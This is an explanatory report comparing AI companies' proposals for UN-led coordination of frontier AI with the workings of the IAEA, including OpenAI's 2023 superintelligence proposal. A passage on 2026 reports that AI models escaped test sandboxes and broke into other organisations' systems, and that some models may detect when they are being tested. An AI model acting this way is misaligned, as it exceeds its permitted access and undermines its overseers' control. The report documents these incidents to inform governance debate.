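# What AI companies say about UN-led coordination of AI, and how their proposals compare with the International Atomic Energy Agency

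## What the United Nations does on AI and what forms coordination can take

International coordination of artificial intelligence (AI) is governments' effort to agree on rules for AI systems and on ways to check that developers follow them. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because few companies can build them but people in almost every country use them and bear the risks. Since 2023, the heads of the largest developers have said that these models need international coordination. Several have cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted peaceful nuclear energy since 1957 and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

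It is hard to decide who should set the rules for frontier models and who should check the models, partly because so few actors build them. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China held 15%. Private firms produced 91% of that year's notable models. Some leading developers now hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but they define the threshold themselves and no outsider verifies it. Outside verification is routine for medicines and aircraft, but the Panel wrote that assurance of safety for frontier models "largely depends on developer goodwill".

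Governments that want to change this can work through the UN or outside it. UN-led coordination runs through a UN body or is at least open to all UN member states. A US-led coalition would bring together selected countries under American leadership, outside the UN system. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, is already roughly a coalition of this kind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

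### From an advisory body to a scientific panel and a dialogue

The UN began with an expert committee of 39 people from 33 countries, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 for twelve months, according to *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Members served in a personal capacity, but industry had a strong presence. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the group, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member. The committee's terms of reference included the functions, form and timeline of a possible new international agency for AI.

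*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, declined to recommend an international AI agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Consultations had persuaded the body that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year. It therefore made seven lighter recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build up expertise in poorer countries, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Much of the reasoning behind these recommendations concerned the exclusion of countries from international work on AI. Seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent non-UN initiatives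 considered, while 118 had joined none.

But the Advisory Body wrote that states might have to consider a stronger institution if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. The possible triggers it named included the prospect of AI that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most intellectual work. The agency's possible duties included setting safety norms, monitoring systems that could threaten international peace, investigating incidents and verifying that states meet their obligations.

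The Advisory Body was cautious about using the IAEA as a template for AI, though it was the obvious one. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of the material and infrastructure. The IAEA's bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas the Body expected weaponised AI to be cheap to build and easy to hide. It also conceded that its own wait-and-see position had a weakness, because AI moves so fast that governments could respond too late if they wait for the threat to appear. To address this, it proposed continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue, which can only work if scientists have access to the same information as developers.

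The General Assembly took up part of this within days, when it adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Member states commit to the scientific panel and the dialogue, according to the text carried by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, under the title *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. They also call on standards organisations to cooperate and ask the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. The Compact does not create an agency. States promise to implement it with respect for their own "policies and priorities", and companies may choose to endorse it.

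On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set out the details of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members who serve for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. It synthesises existing research and publishes one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore give every government the same account of the science, but it cannot recommend laws. The Assembly also gave it no right to test models or demand data from companies.

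The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Each meeting produces a summary written by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second session, in 2027, must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest thing to a negotiation in the resolution. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules or judge whether anyone has broken them. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to staff both bodies from existing resources, and left the decision on whether they continue to a review of the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

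Both mandates cover only civilian AI. Military uses fall to other parts of the UN, including the Security Council, which debated AI in September 2025 (Mishra, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*) and returned to the subject a year later. This division is awkward to apply to frontier models because a hospital and an army can use the same model.

The Assembly had adopted the 2025 resolution by consensus, but when the Panel's members came up for appointment on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, 117 countries voted in favour, and two abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.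 US opposition matters despite the lopsided vote because most of the world's AI computing power is on US territory, and no UN body can oversee the companies there without the US government's help.

### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026 and presented it in Geneva five days later. The report's central point was that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The Panel said the evidence is so poor because companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and some models may detect when they are being tested. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy, saying that doing so would politicise the Panel's work. The United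 Nations (2026) announced that a first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the session of 6 and 7 July. Guterres asked them for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He was asking for much more than the Dialogue can deliver, and most governments had come for something else. In the written consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That priority is sensible for a country with no frontier developer and little compute of its own, but it means that a forum of all member states will tend to spend more time on access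 to AI than on controlling a few American and Chinese laboratories.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs saw views converging: the promise of AI for development when governments weigh it against the risks, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation, for which the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform". None of these is a rule for frontier models. The United States took part at working level and spoke about adoption and economic growth. At a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts were cautiously optimistic because governments of the global South had their first real opening to shape the debate. Others found the talks abstract and the path ahead unclear. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role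 was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra. The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### Forms of coordination, from weakest to strongest

A forum and a scientific panel are the mildest tools governments have for coordination. Governments have used much stronger ones in other fields, and the AI companies' proposals vary widely in how strong a form of coordination they call for.

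A forum gives people a regular place to talk. The Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, brings together governments, companies and civil society but makes no binding decisions. Participants learn what others are doing, and they face no penalty for ignoring the discussion.

A scientific panel adds an agreed account of the facts. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research. Negotiators at the UN climate conferences start from its findings, and the United Nations advisers credited it with making cooperation easier. The climate panel has an advantage over one on AI because climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, whereas much of the best information about frontier models belongs to the companies that sell them.

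Technical standards are another form of coordination. They are agreed ways of measuring, testing or reporting, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The best-known source is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). By the middle of 2024, ISO and its sister organisations had published 117 standards related to AI, up from 3 in 2018, but they had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "safety" and "transparency".

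Certification means that someone tests a product or an organisation against a standard and vouches for the result. In civil aviation, national authorities certify aircraft and airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization sets the common standards and audits the authorities. A plane from New York can then land in Geneva without a new safety audit, and those who fall short risk losing access to foreign markets. If the law requires this approval, it becomes a licence, which an AI developer would have to obtain before training or releasing a model. An industry can also run certification through a self-regulatory body, which its members fund and staff to police one another, usually under government supervision.

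The testing half of this exists in an early form for AI. Several governments run AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But these agreements are voluntary, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

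Certification starts when an applicant submits a product, whereas inspectors go to the site themselves and look for what the owner may have left out. The IAEA does this through its safeguards, which combine declarations, material accounting and inspections. So far, 182 states have accepted comprehensive safeguards.

The most binding form of coordination is a treaty with penalties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans a whole class of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects for compliance. Like the IAEA, it gets its powers from a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Members can suspend the rights of a state that breaks the convention. In 2021 they suspended Syria's vote after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons, a mild penalty for such an offence. The convention has more force within countries, because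 it requires every member to make violations a crime under national law, which extends its reach to private persons and firms.

An international body can have influence without a treaty. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering, and no treaty underlies it. Its members review one another's laws, and governments and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. A small group of countries can put pressure on outsiders this way, though the outsiders may fairly complain that they had no part in writing the rules.

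### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Much of this debate had concerned future systems until the summer of 2026, when two developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. On 21 July OpenAI said that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before and attributed it to an autonomous agent, but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and outside experts pressed the company to publish far more detail. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude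 models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and on 9 September it added a fourth case. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) also describes OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and says that company officials knew about this for weeks and kept quiet. Models that escape containment, and an attacker whose victim cannot identify it, come close to two of the triggers that the Advisory Body had listed in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI called for binding national rules, citing the prospect of AI that accelerates its own development. It said that the full form of this, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, "is not happening today". It also said it was "increasingly convinced" that compatible international standards would be necessary.

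## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

The IAEA was created after a more ambitious plan failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks stalled, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

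President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. An agency would collect uranium from the nuclear powers and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming, while the powers kept their weapons programmes. Negotiators turned the idea into a treaty, the Statute, which took effect on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA (1956).

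Much of the IAEA's Statute still describes the fuel bank that Eisenhower proposed. Members can deposit nuclear material with the agency, which must guard it against theft and avoid storing large amounts in any one country. Few members ever used the agency this way, because countries that wanted reactors and fuel could buy them directly from suppliers. The agency instead came to provide technical help and carry out inspections.

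Joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to accept inspections. Under its Statute, the agency can inspect projects it supplies or supports, and it can inspect anything else only if the states concerned ask it to. The general duty to accept inspectors comes from a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, thirteen years after the IAEA was founded.

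### The bargain and the states it favours

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits other members to help them develop it. The treaty lets the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China keep their weapons for the time being, because they had tested a bomb before 1967. These five countries promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

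Each state then signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and what inspectors may look at depends on the type of agreement. States without nuclear weapons sign comprehensive agreements. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, these cover all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere under the state's control, including material the state has failed to declare. One gap is that a state may take material out of safeguards for a military use the treaty does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine reactor, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

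The five nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements. Each state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The states can also withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and their agreements cover only particular items, such as an imported reactor. The agency found that those items remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to a reprint of its findings by Energy Jobline (2025). The agency does not inspect the three countries' weapons.

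The countries with the most dangerous nuclear programmes therefore face the lightest inspections. India has long called this discriminatory and gives it as a reason for staying out of the treaty. The usual defence is that inspections are meant to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, and that inspectors would learn little by counting civilian fuel in a country that already has thousands of warheads. But non-nuclear states cared about equal treatment. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets while American competitors avoided them. The United States responded in 1967 by offering to open its own civilian plants to inspectors, and the voluntary agreements began with that offer.

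### From a declaration to a finding

Safeguards start with the state's own reporting. The state must keep records of its nuclear material, report changes to the IAEA and describe the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where material could be removed. Uranium ore is largely exempt. The full procedures begin once the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

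Inspectors then go to the site and compare the records with what is there. They count fuel assemblies, check serial numbers, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" in projects that the agency supports, but routine inspections under comprehensive agreements concentrate on agreed points inside declared facilities. Staff must not disclose any industrial secrets they learn.

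Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a seal on a container is intact, inspectors can accept the earlier measurement instead of repeating it. A camera over a storage pool can show whether anyone has moved the fuel. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If it lapses, inspectors may have to measure everything again, and they may never find out what happened during the gap.

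Analysts in Vienna combine these results with satellite images, trade data and published research. They used to judge facilities mostly one by one. Since the 1990s they have increasingly looked at a country's nuclear activities as a whole, because a fuel factory that doesn't fit the declared reactors may point to an undeclared reactor. The agency publishes its conclusions about states every year. The glossary says that "absolute assurance" is impossible and describes the aim as credible assurance, together with deterrence through the risk of early detection.

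The agency sometimes cannot reach a conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2024 the agency drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had little or no nuclear material and still used an old form of the "small quantities protocol", which exempts such states from most inspections. The Board of Governors, the IAEA's main decision-making body, tightened the protocol's standard text in 2005. The IAEA said in 2025 that it could no longer draw conclusions for states that kept the old version because so much time had passed.

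### How much material matters, and how quickly

To judge whether a discrepancy is large enough to matter, IAEA inspectors use the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, the figure allows for losses in manufacturing and is different from a critical mass, the minimum needed for a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which uranium-235 makes up at least 20%. For uranium below that level, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

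The IAEA also aims to detect diversions within one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the pessimistic assumption behind them, that the state has already built its secret workshops, tested its methods and finished the non-nuclear parts of the device. Even so, if converting the material takes only a week or two, detection within a month may leave no time for diplomacy.

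For each period, inspectors work out how much material is missing from the books:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and ends the year with 560 kg. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg, which is five significant quantities by the IAEA's figures.

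The 40 kg gap may also be measurement error. Plutonium in a plant like this is dissolved in acid, stuck in pipes and mixed with waste, and every measurement of it is somewhat uncertain. If the measurements are uncertain by 1% of the 8,000 kg that passes through each year, the annual balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is twice the gap. The example is realistic in scale, since Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

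If inspectors also want to avoid false alarms, they can reliably detect only thefts much larger than 80 kg. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, keeping false alarms down to 5% means raising the alarm only when more than about 132 kg (1.65 standard deviations) appears to be missing. A theft must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities in total, to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm.

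Balancing the accounts every month makes a large, sudden theft easier to detect, because about 667 kg passes through in each period and a 1% measurement error is less than 7 kg. A thief who took a few kilograms every month could still go undetected, since each loss would fall within that error. And if an instrument always reads slightly too high, errors that might otherwise cancel out add up over the year.

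This problem is confined to plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, such as those that reprocess spent fuel, enrich uranium or make fuel. At an ordinary power reactor, the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. But the bulk plants handle the material closest to weapons use, so there the agency depends heavily on cameras, seals, independent instruments and inspectors who are present much of the time.

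### Who decides, and the relation to the UN

If inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the annual conference of all members elects the other 22 by region. Each Board member has one vote, none has a veto, and a simple majority is enough for most decisions. The Board can therefore find that a state has broken its agreement even if a powerful ally of that state objects.

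The Board must tell such a state to correct the violation at once, and must report it to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not comply, the Board can stop the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment and material. If the Board recommends it, the conference can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. These penalties don't hurt a country that can manage without the IAEA's help. Serious pressure, such as sanctions, has to come from governments or the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

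The IAEA is open to all UN member states and works closely with the UN, but the UN does not run it. It has its own treaty, members, budget and governing bodies. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the conference, and neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from outside the agency, so the UN Secretary-General has no authority over an inspection. The agency sends the General Assembly an annual report and must notify the Security Council of matters that concern international peace. It must also consider UN resolutions about its work and, on request, report what it did about them. Members can leave the agency by giving written notice.

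### Safety standards and the budget

The IAEA also writes safety standards for reactors, radiation and waste. These apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists, but the Statute lets the agency apply them elsewhere only when a state asks. National regulators license reactors, and many copy the IAEA's standards into their own rules. The agency cannot close a dangerous plant, but it can send experts to review one if the government invites them. An AI agency modelled on this safety work would mostly give advice, while one modelled on safeguards would need the right to inspect.

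IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget at €442.1 million for 2026. Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating part of that budget, compared with €42.8 million for nuclear safety and security. Total planned resources are €759 million, including about €188 million for activities that still needed voluntary funding. The 180 member states refused to let the regular budget rise with prices and cut 3.8% a year from what the agency had proposed.

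The number of inspections is not growing either, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the 2025 total at nearly 3,000, in 191 states. That year the agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

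### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The system's worst failure was in Iraq, which had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre. The accounts balanced, but these checks could not reveal a programme that Iraq had not declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of it had been at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

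In 1993 the agency began a reform to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state with a protocol in force must provide information about more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It must also let inspectors visit places beyond its declared facilities at short notice and take swabs there to test for traces of uranium or plutonium.

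The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had one in force, according to Energy Jobline's reprint. The agency reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 of these, finding that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. For states without a protocol, it can conclude at most that the declared material remained in peaceful use. The same limit applied to its findings on Iraq in 1990.

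### North Korea and Syria

IAEA inspectors were right to doubt North Korea's account of its nuclear material, but their findings did little to stop its weapons programme. The country declared a small amount of plutonium in 1992, but the IAEA's analysis of samples did not match the declaration. The agency asked to inspect two further sites in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the Board referred the matter to the Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for some years but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 and had to leave again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return "if and when requested" among the agency's goals.

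The agency caught North Korea's false declaration within months, using ordinary accounting and good laboratory work, but it had no way to make the country stay in the NPT. The treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, so a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave.

The Security Council was the obstacle in Syria's case. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and the IAEA later concluded that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. The IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 and reported it to the Council, which took no action. The case progressed only after a new government came to power in Damascus. *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026) reports that the agency removed the non-compliance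 item from its agenda in September 2026.

### Iran up to November 2026

Iran's case shows how much IAEA inspectors depend on access. After its secret nuclear sites were exposed in 2002, Iran signed an Additional Protocol but never brought it into force. The IAEA's Board sent the case to the Security Council in 2006. Over the next four years the Council adopted several resolutions requiring Iran to stop enriching uranium, but Iran ignored most of their provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). A 2015 agreement with the major powers was more effective, as Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and gave the IAEA more information in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

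Iran also stopped following the newer version of a rule on reporting new nuclear facilities, which requires a state to tell the agency as soon as it decides to build one. The original version requires notice only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes Iran as the only country that has significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement but does not follow the newer version.

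By June 2025 the agency had finished a long investigation of older activities in Iran. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that three undeclared locations had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

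At that point, the IAEA estimated, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. This is consistent with Grossi's warning that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The estimate was precise because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total. They have verified none of it since the attacks. In July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of a single significant quantity of such material within one month.

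Several attempts to restore inspections have failed. In July 2025 Iran passed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. In September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return, but it cancelled that agreement in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution. By then the old Security Council resolutions were back in force, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025). In February 2026 satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In June Washington and Tehran reached an interim accord. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi said the accord gave inspectors access, but that Iran's deputy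 foreign minister had already said there were no plans to admit them. Grossi wanted to check first whether the seals on the material were intact.

Iran argues that it cannot run normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It has also told the agency that it worries about the confidentiality of information on its programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and it objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for such information. Its complaint has some force, because the attackers bombed sites that Iran had declared and the agency had inspected, and other governments may become less willing to declare theirs. The IAEA holds that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but also that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran's argument does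 not fully explain its conduct, because in the months before June 2026 it also gave inspectors no access to ten declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had left unharmed. The only exception was the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

The Security Council is as divided over Iran as it was over Syria. In a September 2026 statement listed by Newsroom America, Britain expressed regret that Russia and China had vetoed the mandate of the Council's panel of experts on Iran. When Grossi asked the Council for support in October, Iran's ambassador accused the Council of a double standard that shields the aggressor, according to nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

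In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency admitted that it did not know exactly where Iran's new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium "for a year and a half". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) adds that the four countries saw no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

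## OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an IAEA for superintelligence

OpenAI published the best-known proposal for an AI counterpart to the IAEA on 22 May 2023, about six months after it launched ChatGPT. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is a short post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. It concerns AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The three men thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They also thought such systems might threaten humanity's existence, so the world could not wait for something to go wrong before acting. They cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as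 precedents.

### What OpenAI proposed

The post has three parts: coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and technical safety research. For coordination, OpenAI suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that everyone involved could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, with a new organisation to back up the agreement. OpenAI did not say what the limit should be or how to measure improvement. This is a serious gap because developers can keep to a limit only if they agree on a scale of capability, and in 2023 they had no agreed scale.

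In a four-sentence passage, OpenAI said it expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers complied with safety standards, and impose restrictions on deployment and security. The list ends with "etc.", so OpenAI did not mean it to be complete.

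OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make the proposed agency workable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and a data centre that houses them is much easier to find than a piece of software.

Under the proposal, companies and open-source projects could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI put the systems of 2023 below that line, which by implication included its own GPT-4, and considered their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. This could be seen as self-serving, since OpenAI was asking for strict control of products nobody sold yet and light treatment of the ones it did sell. Its stated reason was that applying the same standards to ordinary models would draw attention away from the dangerous ones, which is a fair concern for any small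 inspectorate. OpenAI also wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. That would make an agreement easier to reach, since the United States and China are unlikely ever to agree on permitted speech.

OpenAI expected other steps to come before an agency. Companies could first volunteer to do some of what an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then impose those requirements themselves. A developer can do much of this alone. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, run a preliminary test of whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously, according to Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). But a company that volunteers can choose its examiner and stop when it likes, and its rivals need not follow. Three years later, the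 agreements under which CAISI tests American models before release are still voluntary.

The technical research was meant to find out how to make a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI called an open question. The agency would depend on the answer, because its inspectors would need to know what to look for. IAEA inspectors know roughly how much plutonium it takes to make a bomb. An AI inspector in 2023 could have tested a model for some dangerous abilities, but could not have certified that a superintelligence was safe, because nobody knew what would make one safe.

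Altman and his colleagues also wanted "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems, with people around the world deciding democratically on the limits. They admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They ended by defending the decision to build superintelligence at all, partly because they believed the benefits would be enormous, and partly because they believed stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway.

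This last argument also applies to OpenAI's own proposal. To enforce a threshold or a yearly cap, an agency would have to find developers who had not declared themselves, which requires much of the same surveillance. The IAEA missed Iraq's weapons programme because its inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. OpenAI could reply that developers have less reason to hide from an agency that lets them continue under supervision than from one that would shut them down. That is probably true of most companies, but less obviously true of a government that wants a military advantage.

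### What the proposal left out

OpenAI presented the post as "initial thinking" and did not include a founding treaty or a list of members. It also did not say what would happen to a developer or country that refused an inspection, and it gave the United Nations no role.

These features give the IAEA what power it has. Without an equivalent of the safeguards agreements, an AI inspector would have no right to enter a data centre. The proposal also gives the UN no role, so "something like an IAEA" could mean an agency for the whole world or a group of selected countries that uses the IAEA's methods.

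In one respect, OpenAI asked for more power than the IAEA has. Its proposed authority could restrict the deployment of an AI system, while the IAEA mostly gives advice on reactor safety. Such an authority would do the job of a national regulator across borders, which makes it closer to the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA that governments created.

The burden would also fall on different countries. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT face the lightest inspections under it, whereas OpenAI's threshold would put the heaviest inspections on the most advanced AI developers. In 2023 these were a few companies, most of them American. The US government would have had to let foreign inspectors examine the country's most valuable technology, and no nuclear power has accepted such inspections of its weapons programme.

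### Altman in the Senate

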